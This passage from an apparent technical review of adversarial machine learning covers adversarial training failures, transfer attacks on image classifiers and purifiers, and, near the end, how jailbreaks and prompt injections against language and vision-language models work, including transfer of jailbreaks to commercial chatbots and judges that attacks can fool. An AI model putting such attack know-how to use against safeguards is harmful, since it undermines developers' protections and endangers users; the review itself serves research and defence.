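| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |

The first row comes from a different architecture and a weaker test, so it is only a rough comparison. In the middle two rows, moving from seven attack steps to one made training nearly six times faster but lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Most of the time saved relative to the original 83 hours came from changes unrelated to the attack.

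### Sudden collapse: catastrophic overfitting

The network in the last row of the table classified 85% of ordinary images correctly but none under PGD, even though it was trained on adversarial examples throughout. Wong and colleagues call this *catastrophic overfitting*. A random start prevented it in their experiments, but doubling the step size to 16/255 brought it back.

The weak attack is the cause. A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust or by gradient masking, which means bending its loss surface so that the first gradient points in a useless direction. The training loss doesn't show which has happened, because it is measured only on FGSM examples, and gradient masking makes those ineffective.

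In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the change by saving a network's parameters every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the FGSM attack used in training no longer pointed toward the weakness that PGD exploited. A three-step PGD test would have missed the problem, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

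Gradient descent did not reverse the collapse because the training loss hardly changed. Pan compared the current parameters with their moving average over recent training, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness.

Researchers have tried many repairs, and *SORA* (2026) groups earlier ones by their main strategy, such as adding random noise or adapting the attack's step size during training. The random start is only a partial remedy. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it merely delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. At a budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured 22.24% robust accuracy for one-step training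 with a random start and 30.65% for 10-step PGD training. According to the paper, the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it closer to the region where a linear approximation holds.

Pan's own fix resets the parameters to their moving average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD drops on a held-out set of images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of four did with it, and those networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the method slightly outperformed a multi-step reference with about half the computation. The method depends on extra loss terms that keep the averaged parameters robust, and resetting did not fix plain FGSM training. It still needs a multi-step attack to detect the collapse, though only once per epoch.

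### Slow decline: robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a milder problem. In ordinary deep learning, engineers often train for as long as they can afford, because accuracy on new data usually keeps improving or at least holds steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. The network continues to improve on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. They call this *robust overfitting*. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their L∞ results are:

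| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final ImageNet figure fluctuated by about nine points over the last epochs, so the size of that drop is uncertain. There was a drop on every dataset, and also under L2 attacks.

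The simplest remedy is to keep the parameters from the best point in training. Rice and colleagues found that this raised the robust accuracy of plain PGD training to 56.8% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. They argue that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from new training algorithms. They chose the stopping point using the test set, which inflates the result somewhat, but the published TRADES figure had the same advantage. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

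Penalties on large parameters and random distortions of the training images did no better than early stopping. Only semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images, did better. This fits the calculation by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs more examples than accuracy. Wu and colleagues later trained on 50 million synthetic images without early stopping and still got one of the best results on CIFAR-10. Plentiful data therefore probably prevents much of the overfitting.

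*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that both the sudden and the gradual failures happen because networks first learn features that several classes share and later forget them. The paper's measure of these features fell to a very low value after a catastrophic collapse, but this timing does not show that the forgetting caused the collapse.

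### Changes that the training left out

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the changes its attacker was allowed to make, but it may do little against others. The two simple classifiers for the data of Tsipras and colleagues show why. An L2 attacker limited to a change of total length 1.5 can apply all of it to one feature, whereas the L∞ attacker can move each feature by at most 0.06.

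| Classifier | No attack | L∞ attack, 0.06 | L2 attack, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 93% |

The L2 attacker defeats the first classifier by moving x₁ from 1 to −0.5. The attacker's best move against the average is to spread the change over all the features, which shifts the average by only 0.015. So training against the L∞ attacker selects the classifier that the L2 attacker can break.

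Real images have the same geometry. An L2 change of length 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, could move a single colour value by 127 brightness steps, while the usual L∞ budget lets each value move by at most 8. L∞ training therefore never exposes a network to such a concentrated change.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much of their MNIST network's protection carried over to attacks outside its training budget. Its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, but it stayed good under L2 attacks up to a length of 4.5, when the changes were large enough to confuse a person. They measured this with PGD alone, so the true L2 robustness may be lower. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking, with listed robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. (L1 is the sum of the changes to all the pixel values.) It reports that testing under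 several norms revealed worst-case failures that the L∞ ranking did not show.

A designer who expects several kinds of attack therefore has to train, or at least test, the network against each of them. Robust accuracy against one kind of attack does not measure how safe the network is in general.

### What scale and synthetic data bought

Much of the improvement since 2017 came from larger networks, longer training and more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers generate new ones with *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training data while keeping the network and the length of training fixed:

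| Share of synthetic images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. Vision transformers overfit badly on small datasets, so other architectures may gain less. Even so, a convolutional network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

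Bartoldson and colleagues also wanted to know how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using seven generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used. Its main version is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. B and E also depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is a floor that no amount of scaling can remove.

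The law suggested that earlier record holders had used networks too large for the number of images they were trained on. With good synthetic data, network size (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at about the same rate. At the previous record's computing budget, a network with less than a third of the parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about a percentage point above the record. A larger run reached 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

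The law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the 73.71% network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the larger computation would take 25,000 modern processors 3,000 years. They conclude that better algorithms and architectures are necessary because scale alone is impractical.

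The predicted plateau is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude and because the fitted formula assumes a floor. Another of the paper's fitting methods has no floor, and for one set of synthetic images it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the floors of 0.56 and 0.55 that the other two methods find for the same images. This doesn't change the practical conclusion, since 10²⁵ operations is still thousands of times the compute used to train the paper's best network.

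Later results also suggest diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues raised their robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97% by using a larger transformer and training it for five times as many epochs. At the speeds they report, this took about 16 times as much computing time. They describe their result as 3.9 points better than the previous best, but it is only 1.3 points better than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

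The extra computation affects whether developers can apply the method to language models. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training LLaMA 7B, a small language model, takes about 4 × 10²² operations. They use a standard approximation based on the model's 6.7 billion parameters and its training text of one trillion words or word fragments. That is some 40 times as many operations as for a moderately robust classifier of tiny photographs. A ninefold increase in computation throughout training would be a heavy burden for a large model. Attacking the model only in a short final stage would take less computation, but the CIFAR-10 experiments cannot show how well that would work on text.

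### Are some of the remaining failures legitimate?

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people classified the altered images and later the originals. On average, they classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they had also correctly classified every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

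The three people were all members of the research team, so this was a small and informal study, but it exposed a flaw in the benchmark. The researchers judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the object on their label. Some were ambiguous, and others seemed to show a different object. If a picture of a horse has come to look like a deer, a classifier that answers "deer" has not made an obvious mistake. Removing these images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

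The human score and the predicted plateau are both close to 90%, but this may be a coincidence. The attacker optimised the images to fool the network, not people. People would probably do worse against an attacker who could compute the gradients of human vision, so 90.46% is an optimistic estimate of human robustness at this budget, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison does show that even a perfect classifier might not score 100% on the benchmark.

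### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* measures how much ordinary accuracy the networks on RobustBench give up. Where published results for exactly the same architecture were available, the average losses were:

| Dataset and attack | Networks compared | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 30 | 8.5 points |
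| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 10 | 14.0 points |

The ordinary networks came from other projects with their own training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Some of the robust networks were also trained on extra data, which probably makes the loss look smaller.

Comparisons within a single team also show that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found a loss of about 10 points on ImageNet. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found the same problem beyond standard photograph collections. The best ordinary networks remained clearly more accurate than the best adversarially trained ones, though larger networks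 lost less accuracy.

Whether the loss of 7.9 percentage points on unattacked inputs is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attack always defeats the ordinary version of Mądry and colleagues' network, while the robust version keeps 45.8% accuracy. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, the two versions make equally many errors when 7.9(1 − q) = 45.8q, which gives a q of about 15%. Below that share, adversarial training increases the total number of errors. An operator might accept this if an error under attack does far more damage than an ordinary one, as with a malware detector. The robust network is worse for an application that nobody has a reason to attack.

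In theory, the conflict between accuracy and robustness could be unavoidable, or better training could remove it. The experiments with synthetic data provide some support for the second possibility, because accuracy and robustness rose together. They are not conclusive, since an ordinary network trained on the same images might also have improved.

Training with a very small perturbation budget can even improve accuracy on unaltered images. *RobustART* (2021) trained several kinds of network on ImageNet against changes of at most half a brightness step. Accuracy on unaltered images rose for transformers and for MLP-Mixers, which are built from simple fully connected layers, but fell for convolutional networks. Adversarial training might therefore be useful for reducing overfitting in some architectures, even when security doesn't matter.

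### Gradients that people can read

Another claimed benefit is that the gradients of a robust network are easier to interpret. The pattern that makes an ordinary network classify a dog as an ostrich looks like noise. If a robust network relies on features that people also use, the attacker has to alter those features, and the changes should make sense to a person looking at the image.

The study by Bartoldson and colleagues offers some support. For 39% of the 727 images that no longer fitted their labels, the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. The attack followed the network's gradients and used no information about human vision, but it produced images that people recognised as another class. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

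This makes a robust network's gradients more useful for finding out what it has learned, because an engineer can push an image towards a class and look at what appears. But the 39% is a share of the images that the researchers had already judged invalid, and amounts to about 280 of the 2,629 successful attacks. In most of the other cases, people could still recognise the original object while the network could not, so even the most robust network in the study relied partly on patterns that people ignore.

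## Transfer experiments: do attacks on one model work on another?

A white-box attack shows a weakness only in the network whose gradients it used. To test whether other networks share that weakness, researchers compute adversarial examples on a *surrogate*, a model whose internals they can access, and feed the same images to a different model, the *target*. They make the images without using the target's gradients or outputs, so the attack can succeed only if the two models fail in similar ways.

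A weakness found in one model is good evidence about other models only if attacks often transfer between them. But frequent transfer also lets an attacker develop attacks on a public model that work on a private one.

### Why some attacks transfer

Let g_s be the surrogate's input gradient and g_t the target's input gradient at the same image. An attacker with an L2 budget ε moves the image by ε in the direction of g_s. Over a short distance, the target's loss then rises by about

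ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ, where cos θ = (g_s · g_t) / (‖g_s‖ · ‖g_t‖).

An attacker with white-box access to the target would follow g_t itself and raise the loss by ε · ‖g_t‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of that increase that remains when the attack is transferred from another model. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers usually average it over many images.

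Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, tied transfer to this alignment. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, list two other factors from the same work: the size of the target's gradient, which also appears in the formula, and the variance of the surrogate's loss. If the surrogate's loss surface depends heavily on random variation in one training run, the attacker may find an input that has high loss on the surrogate but not on the target.

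In the toy classifier example, whether an attack transfers depends on both alignment and budget. Suppose a second classifier also has 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and a current score of 2. The attacker reads the first classifier's weights and moves every input by 0.03 against their signs. Each move lowers the second classifier's score where the two models' weights have the same sign and raises it where the signs differ. The answer flips only if at least 834 signs match, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.67. With a budget of 0.06, 667 matches are enough, a cosine similarity of about 0.33. A large budget can therefore make two rather different models look as if they share a weakness.

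The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs are one reason separately trained networks have similar gradients. Cox and Bunzel also cite a 2017 finding by Tramèr and others that transferable examples can fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions. With so many directions available, the vulnerable regions of two models are more likely to overlap.

Demontis and colleagues also studied model complexity. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that simple models make better surrogates because their gradients are more stable and align better with those of other models. Simple models also make more resilient targets because their gradients tend to be smaller.

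### Success rates on image classifiers

In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow distinguished transfer between models built with the same technique, such as two neural networks, from transfer between models built with different techniques, such as a neural network and logistic regression. Liu and colleagues later proposed attacking several surrogate models at once by averaging their predicted probabilities, since a change that fools several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

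Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, re-ran this method in a benchmark review of more than a hundred transfer attacks. They attacked four convolutional networks together and tested the resulting images on ViT, a vision transformer. An untargeted attack fooled ViT on 32.2% of images. A targeted attack produced the chosen label on 0.0%, although it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on three of the four convolutional networks. A targeted attack has to reach one particular region, which may lie in a different direction in another network, whereas an untargeted attack can cross any boundary around the true class.

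For most of the review, the only surrogate was the convolutional network ResNet-50. The test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an L∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for robust ImageNet networks. These are some of the untargeted success rates:

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
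| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD without the random start. It fooled the surrogate twice as often as FGSM but transferred less well, because the extra steps fitted the image too closely to ResNet-50. The other three attacks are designed to prevent this. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also depends on earlier gradients and a single unusual gradient matters less. MEF searches for a flat region where the loss is high for all nearby images, so a small difference between the surrogate and the target weakens the attack less. OPS accumulates gradients over randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image.

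The last column, for the adversarially trained network, is harder to interpret. The first three attacks have very different success rates in the other columns, but here all three succeed about 40% of the time. The review's formula counts every wrong answer as a success, so the network would probably have misclassified most of those images without any attack.

Targeted attacks remain much less reliable. L2T, which learns how best to combine image transformations, performed best overall, producing the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for ViT. Another method succeeded every time on ResNet-50 but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. On the adversarially trained network, OPS reached 45.2%, while no other method exceeded 0.3%. The review does not explain this exception.

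### How comparisons inflated the claims

The review also found that some attacks published as improvements did worse than earlier ones. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step by using gradients from nearby images, averaged 52.7% over all the networks tested, while the later attacks AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. A new attack can look good if it isn't compared with strong older ones. Other papers compared new attacks that transform the image with attacks that change only the gradient step, even though attacks that transform the image usually transfer better.

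Smaller choices in the experimental setup also affect the results. Some researchers tested adversarial images stored as unrounded numbers, which an ordinary image file can't hold. Others used old ResNet parameters, although newer published versions are more robust. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving the images as files before testing them. They also recommend reporting how much computation an attack needs, because many recent methods calculate gradients for many copies of each image. Their own average success rates include the surrogate model, on which attacks nearly always succeed. Excluding it lowers the average for I-FGSM from 27.7% to 21.7%.

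Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested some of the same attacks more strictly. They used only images that every model classified correctly before the attack, and varied the attack's budget and goal. The targets were three ordinary networks: a modern convolutional one (ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B).

| Goal and budget | OPS on ResNet-50 itself | OPS, average on three targets | PGD, average on three targets |
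|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, 16/255 | 99.8% | 71.9% | 6.2% |
| Any error, 4/255 | 96.4% | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Chosen label, 16/255 | 100.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Chosen label, 4/255 | 95.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The attacks still worked on the surrogate, so poor optimisation does not explain the drop. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that large perturbation budgets overstate transfer because heavy distortion can make any model misclassify an image, whether or not the models share a weakness.

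Distortion alone probably doesn't explain the 71.9%, however. Plain PGD was also allowed to move every pixel by up to 16 steps, and it fooled the same three targets only 6.2% of the time. The toy classifier suggests another reason for the drop, which is that a smaller budget also reduces the effect of a direction that two models share. The relevant row depends on the attacker's goal. Someone uploading a picture to get past a filter may not care whether the change is visible, while a researcher looking for weaknesses that people cannot see should use the smaller budget.

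### When the attacker has to guess

In most of these experiments, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same kind of data. Alecci and colleagues became interested in cases where this can't be assumed while trying to test large technology companies' models through public interfaces. They had to train a surrogate without knowing the target's data, architecture or proportion of training examples in each class.

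They reproduced this uncertainty with three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of photographs through Google and another through Bing. They trained three architectures on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 72 models. They then used every model as a surrogate to attack every model for the same task. With seven attacks and six simple image edits, this came to almost 13,000 tests.

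Architecture mattered most, with attacks doing clearly better when the surrogate and target had the same one, even if their data or class balance differed. Many attacks were almost useless when the architectures differed. TI-FGSM, the only one of the seven attacks designed for transfer, did best. On the task of telling men from women, it succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and differing conditions. The attacks could change pixels by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range as long as a standard similarity score stayed above 0.4, so the changes behind these success rates were not invisible.

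Simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, need no surrogate. Alecci and colleagues compared every edit with every computed attack under all eight conditions. The edit did better in 79, 81 and 101 of the 336 comparisons for each of the three tasks (24% to 30%), mostly when the surrogate and target had different architectures. An attacker who cannot guess the target's design may therefore gain little from computing gradients.

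Class balance affected which errors were easy to cause. If 80% of a model's training images showed dogs, attacks could easily make it mistake a cat for a dog, but the reverse was very difficult. The model had probably learned to favour the common answer. This is a problem for a detector trained on much more harmless than malicious material, because the imbalance makes it easier for an attacker to pass off malicious material as harmless.

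The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues conclude that collecting one's own data can reduce transfer, but they rely on a test that compares attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction. The two models' data differ in both cases, so the comparison cannot measure how much that difference affects transfer. It does show that success depends on the direction of the attack. In the task of telling men from women, attacks on the Google models worked better, and those models were also less accurate to begin with.

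The study also bears on whether simple surrogates are best. Alecci and colleagues say their results contradict Demontis and colleagues, but two of their observations fit the earlier theory. They describe ResNet18, the smallest of their networks with 11 million parameters, as apparently the most effective surrogate, and VGG, the largest with 132 million, as the weakest target. However, they also describe ResNet18's success rates as relatively low, and parameter count is only a rough measure of complexity, so the experiment does not settle the question.

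*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao and colleagues, 2022) studied transfer to commercial online computer-vision services, a setting closer to what a real attacker would face. According to Alecci and colleagues, Mao's team found that attacks built on simpler surrogates do not necessarily transfer better and that no architecture was consistently the best surrogate. Laboratory results therefore may not help an attacker choose a surrogate for a service whose design is secret.

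### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but attacks built on that network may also work better against others. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. In their main transfer test, they built attacks on four small architectures and tried them on eight larger ones. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, using a method that combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker copies of the image.

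| Surrogate | Target | Target's accuracy without attack | Accuracy under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% |

Attacks built on a robust surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by only six points more than attacks built on an ordinary surrogate. For robust targets, the difference was 35 points. Awad and colleagues emphasise that robust networks do worst of all under attacks from other robust networks, but the robust targets were already less accurate before the attack. Under attacks from robust surrogates, they lost about 51 points and the ordinary targets about 52. As a share of their original accuracy, the robust targets still lost more, 80% compared with 66%.

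To explain the effect, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the networks' answers. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the robust network has to interfere with features that many other networks also use, whereas texture is more likely to matter to one network and not to another.

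Close relatives are an exception. EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7 are a small and a large version of the same design. Attacks from the ordinary B0 reduced the ordinary B7's accuracy to 14.4%, while attacks from the robust B0 reduced it only to 22.9%. An attacker who knows the target's design may do better with an ordinary model of the same design.

The study's main weakness is the size of the changes it tested. The robust networks were trained against changes of 2/255 but tested on changes eight times as large. White-box attacks at 5/255 already reduced their accuracy to about 3–13%. The experiment therefore shows that robust networks fail together far outside the range they were trained for, but not how much weakness they share within it.

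Wang, Zheng and colleagues provide a better test, using four robust ImageNet networks and a budget of 4/255. PGD attacks fooled the network they were computed on 14–42% of the time (30% on average), and the other three networks 5.8% of the time on average. Robust networks evidently share weaknesses, but at this budget the success rate was about four fifths lower when the attacker lacked the target's parameters.

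Sharing an architecture did not help attacks transfer much. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that model every time but fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. An attack on the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Training can evidently matter more than architecture.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients. They labelled each colour value in an image as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive, then calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. The similarity was near zero for pairs that included an ordinary network and consistently positive for pairs of robust ones. This fits the theory of Demontis and colleagues. If two networks are already sensitive to the same changes, an attacker has less need for special methods to find them. This helps explain why OPS, though more complex, did no better than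 plain PGD among robust networks, where it averaged 5.9%.

### One attack against many purifiers

The clearest shared weakness in the study was among *purifiers*, which clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Some blur or compress the image. Others use a diffusion model to add noise and then remove it, which is meant to remove the attack as well.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed their attack through one surrogate purifier, DDIM, a fast diffusion method, with only three cleaning steps. Because the cleaning is random, they averaged the gradient over five draws, as in the EOT method of Athalye and colleagues. Each image took 2.3 minutes. They tried the same images on eight other purifiers at a budget of 4/255. The table compares this attack with an attack on the classifier alone and an attack computed through a simple blur.

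| Purifier protecting the target | Attack on classifier alone | Attack through blur | Attack through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The DDIM attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across the eight purifiers and the classifier with no purifier. Most of the diffusion purifiers would have seemed very safe to anyone who tested them only with the attack on the classifier alone.

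The same ResNet-50 classified the images in every case. A real attacker would usually have to guess the classifier as well as the purifier, and a wrong guess could lower these rates considerably. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that if sharing a classifier were enough for transfer, the attack through a blur would have worked against DiffPure too. It did not, so the choice of surrogate purifier matters. But they did not test how much of the 80.4% would remain if the classifier also changed.

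The result undermines the proposal to switch at random between several purifiers so that an attacker never knows which one is in use. If a single altered image can get past all of them, switching adds very little protection.

### Language and vision-language models

For language models, the published claims conflict. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported that jailbreaks computed on open models also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters they could not see. Meade and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found little reliable transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and found that images that jailbroke one model seldom jailbroke another.

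Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest in their review that whether jailbreaks transfer may depend on how much the models' architectures have in common and how similarly they represent words. If so, one successful transfer is weak evidence that an attack will work on an unrelated model, and one failure does not show that closely related models are safe.

An experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues with vision-language models fits this explanation. They kept the language model (LLaVA-1.5-7B) fixed and changed only the *visual encoder*, which converts a picture into a form the language model can use. One encoder was CLIP, a standard model, and the other three had been made robust by adversarial training. The attack changed the picture by at most 4/255 to make the system answer a question about it wrongly.

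| Encoder in the target system | Attack computed on CLIP | Attack computed on FARE | Attack computed on TeCoA | Attack computed on SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ordinary) | 35.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| FARE (robust) | 0.0% | 13.8% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| TeCoA (robust) | 0.6% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| SimCLIP (robust) | 0.0% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Attacks computed on CLIP almost never worked on the robust encoders, even though the rest of the system was identical. Between FARE and SimCLIP, transferred attacks were nearly as successful as white-box ones. With SimCLIP as the target, attacks computed on FARE succeeded 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for white-box attacks. These rates are low, and causing a wrong answer about a photograph is much easier than causing a jailbreak. Still, the experiment shows that the way a single component is trained can determine whether models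 share almost all of their weaknesses or almost none.

### Publishing a robust model

Publishing a robust model lets outsiders test it, which is how researchers discovered that many earlier defences did not work. It also gives attackers a surrogate, and how much that matters depends on what other systems the defender runs.

If the published model is also the deployed one, an attacker has white-box access and doesn't need transfer. If the deployed model is a different member of the same family, the risk varies widely. Among the robust ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, keeping the target's parameters secret reduced the attack's success from about 30% to 6%. Between FARE and SimCLIP, secrecy made almost no difference. A defender therefore needs to measure transfer from the public model to the private one before relying on secrecy.

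Withholding the model may not help either. Attackers can download robust image classifiers from RobustBench and, if one is similar enough to the target, develop the attack on it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest making deployed defences different from one another, for example by training them so that their sensitive regions do not overlap. They have not yet shown that this can be done without losing robustness.

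Testing against every possible surrogate is impossible, so Cox and Bunzel propose choosing a few by their similarity to the target model. They measure this with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel suggest attacking the target using at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 and at least one that scores below about 0.35, and preferably five or more surrogates in total. The similar surrogates should reveal weaknesses that the target shares with similar models, and the dissimilar ones may reveal others. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments with this procedure. The results for robust networks also suggest caution, because attacks made on a surrogate with exactly the target's architecture can still fail to reveal nearly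 all the target's weaknesses if the two were trained differently.

The same caution applies to generalising from a white-box result. If an attack succeeds on one network, that is a reason to try it on others, starting with those that share the first network's training method or components, but it isn't evidence about the others until someone has tested them.

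## Language models: gradient attacks compared with search, trained attackers and people

On image classifiers, attacks that use gradients usually beat attacks that don't. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true for language models. If a person typing into a chat window can find failures that a gradient attack misses, passing a white-box test is poor evidence that a model will withstand attackers who have less access to it.

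Most of the research concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text in a web page, email or file that makes a model follow a stranger's instructions instead of the user's.

### Why gradients help less on text

A language model takes *tokens* as input, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each one into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. An attacker can compute how changes to those numbers would affect the loss, just as with pixels. But while an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, they can only change a token by replacing it with another, whose embedding may be far from the original's.

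Suppose each token is represented by a single number s, the current token has s = 0, and the attacker wants to lower a loss of s² − 2s. The slope at s = 0 is −2, so the gradient predicts that raising s by 0.1 will lower the loss by 0.2, close to the true drop of 0.19. But if the nearest other token has s = 3, the gradient predicts a drop of 6, while switching to that token raises the loss by 3.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) considers an attacker who may choose 25 tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000, which allows 10¹²⁵ different texts, far too many to try one by one.

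Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on text have no natural limit. In an image attack, the budget ε keeps the true label fixed. A jailbreak doesn't need a budget, because developers want the model to withhold dangerous instructions whatever the prompt looks like. Researchers therefore let the attacker write anything, which makes the attacker stronger. But without a budget, they can't compare two defences at the same setting or certify that a defence holds within a set limit.

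Harmfulness has no formula either. An image classifier's loss follows directly from the true label, but someone attacking a language model has to optimise a stand-in, often the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request. Researchers then usually ask another language model to judge whether the answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. The attack may also fool the judge, and a defence that used the same judge to filter its answers would get a perfect score by definition.

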